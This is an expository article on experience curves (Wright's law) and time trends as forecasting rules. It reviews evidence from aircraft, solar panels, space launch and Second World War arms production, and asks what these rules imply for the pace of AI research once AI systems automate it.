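# Can experience curves forecast the pace of automated AI research?

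## What an experience curve is, and what it would mean for AI research

An experience curve, also called Wright's law after the American engineer T. P. Wright, describes how the cost of making something falls as its makers gain practice. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of one unit falls by the same percentage. The rule comes from aircraft manufacture, where planners used it to schedule production and negotiate contracts, and analysts have since applied it to ships, memory chips and solar panels. AI forecasters are interested in it because AI systems have begun to do some of the research that improves AI, and the rule offers one prediction of how a technology's pace changes when the effort behind it suddenly grows.

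### From aircraft to solar panels

According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright began to study how the cost of aircraft varied with quantity in 1922 and published the result in 1936, when he was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. As Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence and found that the falling curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. He had little data, with one series ending before the 150th aircraft and another before the 40th. Later studies of aircraft assembly settled on a pattern that Hirschmann (1964) describes in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, in which the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much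 as the fiftieth.

Wright had several explanations. Workers became more proficient, longer runs spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the job. Only the first is clearly learning, since the others could come from large-scale production alone. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care not to call the finding a learning curve.

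Others applied the idea more widely and less carefully. Studies of shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors found the same straight line. In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) extended the claim from labour to every cost of getting a product to its user, including research and advertising, and said these costs fell 20–30% per doubling. The name "experience curve" took hold with this broader version.

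Solar panels are now the standard example. The industry's roadmap, VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), calculates a learning rate of 26% for module prices from 1976 to 2025. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that the figure was 24.9% two editions earlier, so the estimate still changes even with half a century of data. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives a lower figure, measured against installed capacity. The gap compounds, so after ten doublings a 26% rate leaves the price at 5% of its starting level, while a 20% rate leaves it at 11%.

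### The formula and its arithmetic

Let X stand for cumulative production, C(X) for the cost of a unit once makers have produced X of them, and C₁ for the cost of the first. The law is then

C(X) = C₁ · X^(−b)

where b is the experience exponent. Taking logarithms gives log C = log C₁ − b log X, which is Wright's straight line, with slope −b. To see what a doubling does, divide the cost at 2X by the cost at X:

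C(2X) / C(X) = (2X)^(−b) / X^(−b) = 2^(−b)

Both C₁ and X cancel, so the percentage fall is the same from the tenth unit to the twentieth as from the millionth to the two-millionth. That fall is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024 and bring unit cost down to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what the first unit cost. Another ten would bring it to a little over 1%, but would take total production to more than a million units. Each doubling cuts cost by the same 20% but requires twice as much additional production as the one before.

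Real exponents vary around this example. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, gives Wright's own as one third, a learning rate of 21%. In 1947 Crawford and Strauss fitted the wartime records of 118 aircraft models and got 0.327, or 20%; dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, thinks this study probably made 20% the industry's standard. Labour hours fell faster for the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle. The first five aircraft of the main production version, delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and 35 months later the figure was 15,316. Mishina's simplest fit to the programme gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%.

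Two conventions in the older literature can confuse new readers. Engineers named the curve after the percentage of the cost that remains after each doubling of cumulative output, so an "80 per cent curve" has a learning rate of 20%, and a "90 per cent curve" has a slower rate of 10%. Wright's equation also described the average hours per aircraft for all aircraft built so far, while later authors mostly used the hours for the latest one. After the first few units, the two lines run parallel on log-log axes, so the same exponent applies to both.

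### The rival rule, a trend in time

The other way to forecast a technology is to look at the calendar. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that, in the version Our World in Data gives, the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled every two years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, generalise it to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. In the notation used above,

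C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

where t is the time in years, C₀ the cost at the start and m the rate of decline. Cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − e^(−m), every year. Production does not appear in the formula, and neither does spending. Mishina calls the thinking behind such a rule "learning by thinking", as opposed to learning by doing: improvement that needs the passage of time and does not depend on output.

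The rules sound like opposites, yet on most data they are very hard to tell apart. The reason, which Nagy and colleagues credit to Sahal, takes one line of algebra. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, as X = X₀ · e^(gt). Put that into Wright's law and the result is

C(t) = C₁ · X₀^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

which is a time trend with m = bg. So long as g holds steady, the same series of costs fits both rules, and its analyst can call the progress a matter of years or a matter of experience without fear of contradiction. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production in almost every one of 62 technologies, and the two rules forecast costs about equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead.

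The two rules give different forecasts when production stops growing steadily. For example, a factory with a 20% learning rate might have made 1,000 units at a current cost of $100 each. For three years its cumulative output doubles annually, and cost falls 20% a year under either rule. In the fourth year a large order arrives, and the factory makes 24,000 units instead of the planned 8,000. After that, its annual output goes back to doubling.

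| Year | Cumulative output (thousands) | Cost by the experience curve | Cost by the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | 4 | $64 | $64 |
| 3 | 8 | $51 | $51 |
| 4 | 32 | $33 | $41 |
| 5 | 80 | $24 | $33 |
| 6 | 176 | $19 | $26 |

With the large order, cumulative output doubles twice in one year, so cost falls 36% that year on the experience curve and 20% on the time trend. The yearly fall on the experience curve then shrinks to 26%, to 22%, and back towards 20%. Tripling output once gives the factory a lasting head start of about a year and a half, but doesn't permanently speed up the fall in cost. For cost to keep falling by 36% a year, cumulative output would have to keep quadrupling every year.

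By the same arithmetic, if the factory had held output flat at 8,000 units a year from the fourth year on, the yearly fall in cost would have been 20%, then 12%, then 9%. BCG noted in 1968 that the annual decline in cost fades towards zero where production does not grow. A forecaster who relied on the calendar would have missed this slowdown as well as the speed-up.

Growth theory in the 1950s treated technical progress as something that arrived with the passage of time. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1971) objected that trend projections of this kind are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse, "not policy variables". Arrow's alternative, learning by doing, made progress a product of experience, which people can choose to have more of, unlike time. According to Geanakoplos's summary, Arrow surveyed theories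 of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. That conclusion is awkward for a theory based on making the same airplane repeatedly, but it suits research rather well.

### How AI software improves

Developers make AI systems more capable in two broad ways, by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding methods that achieve more with the same compute. They can use more compute in training, when the system adjusts itself to large amounts of data, or later, when it works through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report* that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger training runs continue to help.

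The usual measure of better methods is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The *'experience curve' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists an early measurement. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image classification, had halved every 16 months since 2012. Required compute here corresponds to unit cost in a factory. Hernandez and Brown stated their result as a trend over time.

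Researchers produce such a trend by thinking of changes to the training method, writing the code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Most ideas fail. The work takes skilled people, and it takes chips because researchers usually have to test an idea about training in a trial run before they know whether it helps. Faster machines therefore let them try more ideas in the same time. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) lists this as one of four links between hardware and software. The other three are that faster machines make a given algorithm perform better, new software puts larger clusters to use, and either kind of improvement makes a system quicker at the same task.

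Automating AI research means having AI systems do parts of it that people used to do, and it can be partial or full. A system that writes code to a researcher's specification automates one step, but the researcher still chooses the experiments. Under full automation, AI systems would run the whole cycle from idea to conclusion, and people would at most set the goals. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most AI research.

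### Why a forecaster has to choose

Automation would make research effort jump because AI systems can be copied. A new human researcher takes years to train, but once a company has one AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each improvement to the system improves every copy. Research labour could then multiply within months. Experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, would not multiply with it, so the size of the jump in total effort depends on how heavily experiment compute should count.

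The ImageNet figure is a halving of required compute every 16 months. If cumulative research effort had doubled every 16 months, an assumption made only for illustration, the exponent would be 1, meaning that required compute halves with each doubling of effort. For AI research, this exponent is called the return to research. If automation then shortened the doubling time of cumulative effort to four months, the time trend would still have required compute halving every 16 months, making methods 2.8 times as efficient after two years. The experience curve would have it halving every four months, making them 64 times as efficient. Both forecasts would have fitted the past record equally well.

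The larger number assumes that the exponent stays the same when AI systems replace people and that effort keeps growing at the new pace. A single jump in effort, as in the factory, gives a head start, but progress then returns to its old rate. Whether effort keeps growing depends on the progress it produces, because better AI systems are also better researchers. If that feedback is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without any more chips, a possibility called a software intelligence explosion. Wright's law gives cost at a given level of experience, so a forecaster must also predict experience, which a time trend doesn't require. For solar panels, that means estimating future demand. For automated AI research, it means predicting research effort, which depends partly on the progress being forecast.

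Bengio and colleagues think AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They give AI speeding up AI research as one possible cause of such acceleration, and a trend based only on time does not include that cause.

The proposal to treat AI like other technologies in this respect is more than a decade old. In 2015, Brundage complained that debates about AI, on topics from mass unemployment to runaway machine intelligence, relied on unwritten models of progress. He called for a dynamic model driven by time "or some measure of effort", citing the work of Nagy and colleagues as a precedent. He suggested measuring effort in research years adjusted for quality, and pointed to studies of clean energy that had used funding. Hirschmann's 1964 account of the industrial curve makes it easier to extend the idea from factories to laboratories. He argued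 that technological progress is a kind of learning, and that the curve reflects the work of engineers and other specialists as well as production workers' growing skill.

To apply the rule to AI research, a forecaster first has to learn how well experience has predicted progress in older technologies, and whether it causes that progress or only correlates with it. The forecaster then chooses what to count as progress and experience in AI, fits the curve, and tests it against a plain time trend. These steps need to come before asking whether the slope holds once research is automated, what takeoff speed it implies, and whether the acceleration inside AI companies in 2026 is consistent with it.

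## How cumulative production and the calendar compare as predictors

Analysts compare the two rules by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to a technology's record up to some past year, forecasting the years that follow and measuring each forecast's error. This is a harder test than fitting the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data and still forecast badly. Among the main hindcasts, an early one covering 12 technologies found that cumulative production forecast much better than the calendar, while later ones covering 62 and 51 technologies found it only very slightly better.

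### An early win for experience

Alberth (2008), in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, reported that forecasts based on cumulative capacity were "vastly superior" to forecasts based on time. The working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, describes the experience forecasts. Alberth collected price records for 12 technologies, including solar panels, Brazilian ethanol, memory chips and the Ford Model T. For each one, Alberth fitted Wright's straight line to the first two data points, forecast the price after one to six more doublings of cumulative output, and checked the forecasts against the record. Alberth then added the next data point and repeated the process, producing up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead.

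On logarithmic scales the errors were roughly symmetrical and centred close to zero. For forecasts six doublings ahead, the average error was about 5%, over a span in which a 20% learning rate would cut cost by 74%. However, high and low forecasts cancelled out in this average, and only four technologies had records long enough to test forecasts that far ahead. Individual forecasts could miss by nearly as much as the technology had improved. For electricity from combined-cycle gas plants, forecasts made two doublings (eight or nine years) ahead ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it, and the cost fell by only 22% in the whole 16-year record.

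Forecast errors that average to zero on a logarithmic scale still average to an overrun in money. A cost of twice the forecast and a cost of half the forecast are equally large misses on that scale, but the first adds 100% to the bill and the second saves only 50%. Alberth found that average costs in money were indeed above the forecasts, and more so at longer horizons, so budgets based on experience curves have to allow for overruns.

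### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues found the near tie when they compared six formulas for predicting cost. They gathered yearly production and inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each of a series of past dates, they fitted every formula by least squares to all the earlier data and forecast the costs in the rest of the record. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost.

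| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright |
| Moore (time trend) | Calendar year | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
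| Nordhaus | Calendar year and cumulative production | Good fit to past data, large and erratic forecast errors |

The gap in forecast accuracy between Wright's law and the time trend was small and of borderline statistical significance. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Some technologies, such as beer and aluminium, were easy to forecast, and others were hard. For a single technology, volatility is therefore a bigger source of forecast error than the choice between experience and time.

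Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus formula from their final ranking because its errors had the pattern of overfitting. A forecaster might want to use this formula most, because it is meant to estimate from the data how much of the improvement is due to time and how much to experience. But the two rise together in nearly every record, so a regression can attribute almost all of the improvement to either one, or give one a large effect and the other an opposite effect that offsets it, with hardly any loss of fit. If time and experience then stop moving together, the forecast can be badly wrong.

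Goddard's formula, which includes no learning effect, did only a little worse than Wright's. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that economies of scale explain part of the improvement. They add that annual production seldom fell much in their data, so it mostly rose along with cumulative production, and the effects of the two were hard to separate.

### Why the early result did not hold up

Alberth regressed the level of cost on the level of experience, as did Nagy and colleagues. That method treats every departure from the line as temporary, so after an unusually expensive year the forecast drops back to the line. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, instead related each year's change in the logarithm of cost to that year's change in the logarithm of experience. In this version a shock to cost is permanent, and each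 forecast starts from the latest cost. They switched because, in about half of their products, the regression on levels showed a warning sign of spurious correlation, which can appear between any two series that trend steadily.

They tested both rules on 51 products, mostly chemicals, with some energy technologies, electronics, consumer goods and food. Each test fitted the rules to six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the difference showed mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to average. In the great majority of cases, the two rules erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

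Lafond and colleagues note that Alberth's study differed in both data and method. The data are the likelier cause of the disagreement, because Nagy and colleagues also regressed levels on levels and still found the two predictors nearly tied once they had 62 technologies. With 12 technologies, a few unusual records can determine the result. Alberth also measured the forecast horizon in doublings, so most of the long-range tests came from fast-growing products. The memory-chip record covered more than 20 doublings, compared with two for nuclear power.

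The way Lafond and colleagues estimated early production may have made the two rules agree more closely. Production records seldom begin with the first unit made, so analysts have to guess how much experience had already built up. Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier production had grown at the average rate of the later record. This makes experience start out growing at that rate, and the two rules agree when growth is steady. The assumption also produces some odd exponents, such as 2.6 for American milk, whose production grew by less than 1% a year. That exponent would mean that each doubling of experience cuts cost by more than 80%. However, Nagy and colleagues counted production only from the first recorded year and got much the same result.

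### Steady growth and Sahal's identity

Wright's law becomes a time trend when experience grows steadily. This result, known as Sahal's identity, still holds when costs are noisy. If the logarithm of experience rises by the same amount g every year, Wright's law and the time trend both describe the yearly change in log cost as a fixed fall of bg plus a random shock, so they give the same forecast with the same noise around it.

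The identity holds closely in real data. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.380 and annual growth in log experience of 0.318. The product is 0.121, which matches the annual fall in cost, measured separately. When they forecast panel prices with both rules, assuming experience would keep growing at its past rate, the central forecasts were almost identical and the error bands differed only slightly.

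Growth in experience is steady largely because cumulative production is a running total. One year's output is usually a small part of everything made so far, so a boom or a slump barely shifts the total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing:

variance of growth in experience ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 when g is small. If production grows by about 10% a year and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of experience varies by only about two. Slow-growing industries get the most smoothing, since their past output is largest relative to the current year's.

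The most informative products are therefore the few whose experience grew unevenly. The table lists the five of the 51 whose experience grew most unevenly, followed by solar panels. The last two columns give the typical yearly change in log cost that each rule leaves unexplained, so lower is better.

| Product | Yearly growth in experience | Standard deviation of that growth | Unexplained by time trend | Unexplained by Wright's law |
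|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.824 | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Solar panels | 0.318 | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.145 |

Wright's law fits clearly better for titanium sponge and slightly better for solar panels. The time trend fits better for laser diodes, wind turbines and polystyrene, and the two fit magnesium about equally well. These figures measure the fit to whole records, so they are weaker evidence than hindcasts. Still, if cost closely followed experience from year to year, Wright's law should have its largest advantage in these cases, but it has a clear advantage only for titanium sponge.

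Lafond and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Magee and colleagues (2016), who measured experience by the number of patents issued each year. In fields where patenting did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially, as a time trend would predict. Patents are a rough measure of experience, but they are closer to research effort than factory output is, so the result weakens the case for applying Wright's law to research.

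### How large the errors should be

A forecast is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the time trend. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks are independent, with variance K². The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the annual fall, then extends it τ years ahead. (Here m is a number of years, not the rate of decline.)

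Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. A new shock arrives in each of the τ years, and the variances of these shocks add up to K²τ. The estimated annual fall is also somewhat wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster applies it τ times over, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

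More data shrink the second term, the estimation error, but not the first. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover, and at longer horizons the estimation error is larger.

If K = 0.1, cost typically lands about 10% above or below its expected change each year. With five yearly changes of data and a five-year horizon, the variance is 0.01 × (5 + 5) = 0.10. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.32 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^0.32, or about 1.37, in cost. About two-thirds of outcomes should therefore fall between 73% and 137% of the forecast. The factor drops to 1.28 with 20 yearly changes instead of five, and rises to 2.7 with five changes and a 20-year horizon.

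Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but they were larger. One reason is that the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record. With only five annual changes, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K². The actual squared errors were about twice as large again because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. In the example, the two corrections together raise the typical miss from a factor of 1.37 to about 1.9.

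Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable over such periods. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although chance could explain the difference up to 11 years ahead.

These results probably look better than they should because the technologies were selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to drop. Alberth acknowledges a similar bias, since all 12 technologies in that test had some success. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, and analysts seldom publish curves for products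 that failed to improve.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. Across their sample, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual fall in log cost. Better algorithms halved the compute required for image classification every 16 months, a fall of about 0.52 a year in log terms. If the same relation held for AI software, K would be about 0.4, and the simple formula would give an error factor of 3.5 in the five-year example instead of 1.37.

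### The error band around an experience curve

A forecaster who uses Wright's law has to estimate the exponent b instead of an annual fall. Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula:

error variance = K²(τ + (τ²/m) × g_f² / (g_p² + σ²))

Here K² is the variance of the cost changes that experience does not explain. Log experience grows by an average of g_p per year in the past data and g_f per year over the forecast period, and σ² is the variance of its yearly growth in the past data.

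The first term is the same as before, since new shocks arrive whichever rule the forecaster uses. The fraction in the second term compares how far the forecaster wants to extend the curve with how precisely past data determine its slope, b. The numerator is larger when the forecast covers more growth in experience, which magnifies any error in b. The denominator is larger when past growth was fast or uneven. Uneven growth makes the estimate of b more precise because the forecaster can compare how cost responds to fast and slow growth in experience.

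If growth was steady and continues at the same rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is identical to the one for the time trend. In other cases the two formulas differ, as the table shows for the same example, with K = 0.1, five yearly changes and a five-year horizon.

| Growth in experience | Fraction | Error variance | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady in the past, unchanged in future | 1 | 0.100 | 1.37 |
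| Uneven in the past (σ equal to g_p), same average in future | 0.5 | 0.075 | 1.32 |
| Steady in the past, twice as fast in future | 4 | 0.250 | 1.65 |
| Uneven in the past, twice as fast in future | 2 | 0.150 | 1.47 |

Uneven growth in the past makes Wright's law forecasts only modestly more precise, which is another reason Wright's law did not perform much better in the hindcasts. Faster growth in the future reduces precision by more. When growth doubles, error in the slope adds four times as much to the forecast variance, and a jump in AI research effort would widen the forecast band in the same way.

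The time trend's error band does not widen when growth in experience speeds up, but this is no advantage if Wright's law is true, because the time trend's forecast will then be too high. Suppose the learning rate is 20%, so that b is 0.32, and yearly growth in log experience rises from 0.3 to 0.6. After five years, cost would be 62% of its starting level under the time trend and 38% under Wright's law. The time trend's forecast would be too high by 0.48 in logarithms, which is 1.5 times the standard deviation of 0.32 given by its own formula.

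### What it is worth to know future production

All these hindcasts gave Wright's law information about later production that no forecaster has. Nagy and colleagues predicted cost from the cumulative production recorded for each later year. Alberth predicted cost after a given number of doublings, without having to predict when those doublings would happen. Lafond and colleagues state that they assumed future production was known. The time trend used only the date. Wright's small lead therefore overstates how well it would have predicted the cost in a given year, because a forecaster would first have had to predict production.

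The first step, forecasting future production, can go wrong. Alberth describes a 2004 review by Schaeffer of old solar power forecasts, which found that neither engineers' estimates nor experience curves had been very accurate, partly because forecasters had wrongly assumed that recent market growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue. Nagy and colleagues used the time trend for their own forecast of solar electricity costs, which doesn't require a production forecast.

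If V is the variance of the forecaster's error in predicting the logarithm of future experience, that error adds roughly b²V to the variance of the overall forecast error. Whether this matters depends on how uncertain experience is compared with everything else. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent figure for solar power. Its forecasting method, built from the growth of 120 mature technologies, gives a 90% interval for yearly solar output in 2050 of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a 16-fold range.

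Yearly output is roughly proportional to the panels in place, so the ends of this range are about four doublings of experience apart. With the exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar panels, panels in 2050 would be about 2.9 times as expensive under slow growth as under fast growth. Applied to the noise and length of the solar record, the simple formula gives a 90% range of about 19-fold from shocks and estimation error alone. Adding the uncertainty about production widens it to about 23-fold. For a technology like solar power, not knowing future production adds fairly little uncertainty to a long-range cost forecast, mainly because such forecasts are already so imprecise.

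The calculation would change if we couldn't tell whether experience would grow a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold, because that uncertainty could outweigh the noise. This is a real possibility for AI research effort, given the feedback between effort and progress.

Lafond and colleagues note that where growth is likely to continue as before, the time trend is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate. Where someone controls production, as a government does when it subsidises solar panels, it is more useful to estimate cost at different levels of production. The time trend cannot provide that estimate, and Wright's law can do so only if experience causes the improvement, which these hindcasts do not establish.

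### Tests in which growth changed

Other tests have required forecasters to predict cumulative production too, or have covered periods in which growth sped up. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, forecast the costs of six energy technologies using various past years as starting points, then compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from Wright's law and from time trends had central values closer to the outcome than experts' estimates did, and their ranges contained it much more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces, which made the past a poor guide.

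Space launch is a newer case with an even sharper change of pace. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900, with a learning rate of 21% per doubling of cumulative payload. Wright's law accounted for 79% of the variation in log cost and a time trend for 74%. Since 2000 the figures have been 95% and 91%. As in the hindcasts, experience fits the data slightly better than time does.

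Terzi and Nicoli then ran a hindcast using projected payloads instead of the true ones. They fitted Wright's law to data up to 2015, projected payload from its past growth and compared the resulting costs with actual costs over the next ten years. Actual costs stayed within the margin of error until 2023 in the best version, which assumed that payload would grow at its 30-year average rate, while a purely statistical extrapolation of payload did worst. They conclude that their method probably underestimates future falls in cost. Annual payload grew by an average of 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020, which a projection made in 2015 from past growth would have missed.

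The slope also changed, with cost falling by about 17% per doubling during the Cold War and about 44% afterwards. A forecaster in 1989 who extended the Cold War curve would have predicted much too little progress, even with perfect knowledge of future payloads. The error formulas don't account for this risk because they use a single exponent throughout.

The formulas also assume that the forecaster has drawn the boundaries of the technology correctly. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that split water to make hydrogen, divided experience between designs, regions and parts of a plant in several defensible ways. The cost projections differed materially even with the same assumed learning rate. A forecaster who pools all experience into a single total assumes that what one producer learns reaches all the others, and the formulas do not include the error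 that results if that assumption is wrong.

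## Whether experience causes the improvement

An experience curve can predict costs well for decades and still lead a forecaster to wrongly predict what would happen if someone deliberately raised output or effort. Costs may fall as experience grows because experience lowers costs, because lower costs attract buyers and so add experience, or because something else lowers costs while production happens to grow. Any of these can put the data on the same straight line, but only the first means that a jump in research effort would speed up AI progress. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the fitted slope is due to experience lowering costs.

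### How a slope appears without any learning

In 2014 the economist William Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed with two equations how an experience curve can overstate learning. Let w be the true experience exponent, meaning the effect that experience really has. Cost also falls at a yearly rate h for every other reason, including research and development (R&D), economies of scale and ideas from outside the industry. If experience grows at rate g, cost falls each year by

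p = h + wg

Buyers respond to the lower price. If price falls as fast as cost, and each 1% off the price raises sales by e%, then output grows by

g = z + ep

where z is growth in sales for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes. With steady growth, cumulative output grows at the same rate as yearly output, so g is the growth of experience too. Substituting each equation into the other gives

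p = (h + wz) / (1 − we)

g = (z + eh) / (1 − we)

provided that we is less than 1. (Otherwise lower costs and higher sales would drive each other on without limit.) A forecaster who fits Wright's law measures how far cost falls per unit of growth in experience, which is p divided by g. The denominators cancel, leaving

fitted slope = (h + wz) / (z + eh)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so w = 0, and outside progress lowers cost by 3% a year. Suppose also that sales would grow by 3% a year at a constant price, and that e = 1. The falling price then adds another 3% a year to sales, so output grows by 6% a year. The fitted slope is 0.03/0.06 = 0.5, which gives an apparent learning rate of 29% even though experience has no effect. That is higher than the published estimates for solar panels, which run from about 20% to 26%.

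Dividing the first equation by g gives a simpler version of the same result:

fitted slope = w + h/g

The error is the rate of outside progress, h, divided by the growth rate of experience. It is zero if there is no outside progress, however strongly buyers respond to price. If buyers in the example ignored price, output would grow by only 3% a year and the fitted slope would be 1, even further from the true value. If outside conditions are pushing costs up, h is negative and the curve understates learning.

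In real, noisy data, a chance fall in cost leads buyers to buy more, and the extra output then looks like the cause of the fall. Thompson showed in a 2012 simulation that this produces a false effect of experience even when cost depends only on time and persistent shocks.

More data of the same kind would not help. The three industries in the table below all have e = 1, z = 0.03 and the same history, in which cost falls 3% a year while experience grows 6%. Their costs diverge only when a large customer triples the growth rate of experience to 18% a year.

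| True exponent (w) | Outside progress (h) | Fitted slope | Yearly fall in cost before | Yearly fall in cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3% | 9% |

Nordhaus also tested for the problem in aggregate and industry data and found that estimates of learning changed with the specification. When he added a time trend, some industry exponents changed by more than a factor of ten, often to values that make no economic sense. He worried about the effect on climate policy, because a model that overstates learning will favour whichever energy technology has the most exaggerated slope.

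### Arms production in the Second World War

To separate learning from outside progress, an analyst needs a period when experience grew unevenly, for reasons that had little to do with cost. American arms production in the Second World War comes close. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, argue that battlefield needs drove this demand. In 1940, procurement officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three, beginning with speed of delivery, and price was not among them.

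Ford's M-20 armoured car is an example of the uneven growth. Ford started making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September, and had cut output drastically by the following spring. Labour per vehicle kept falling even as output fell. This counts against the idea that labour per vehicle depends mainly on the current rate of production. But a steady time trend would also have kept labour falling, so this one case cannot show whether experience caused the improvement.

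Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled many products, using three sets of records. One has monthly labour hours for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles. Another, from a formerly classified handbook, has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The last has price indices for branches of the War Department. For each set they estimated, in effect,

change in log cost = −a − w × (change in log experience) + noise

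with the same a and w for every product. The constant a is the outside trend, or how far cost would fall in a month without any growth in experience. Time and experience still rose together, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.86, but an earlier study of chemicals in peacetime had correlations above 0.9. That difference was enough to give fairly stable estimates.

In the labour records, hours per unit fell by 6.6% a month on average while experience grew by 20.1%. The estimated exponent is 0.217, so experience accounts for about 4.4 points of the monthly fall (0.217 × 20.1). The outside trend accounts for the other 2.2 points, a third of the fall.

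| Records | Slope without an outside trend | Slope with an outside trend | Outside trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its prepublication version did, that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. The estimated role of experience is largest in the labour records, but these cover only one kind of cost and come mostly from the aircraft industry, which was improving unusually fast. Manufacturers were also adding machinery, which saves labour hours but doesn't necessarily save as much money. The unit costs cover a wider range of products and include all inputs, so they are probably the better guide to technology in general.

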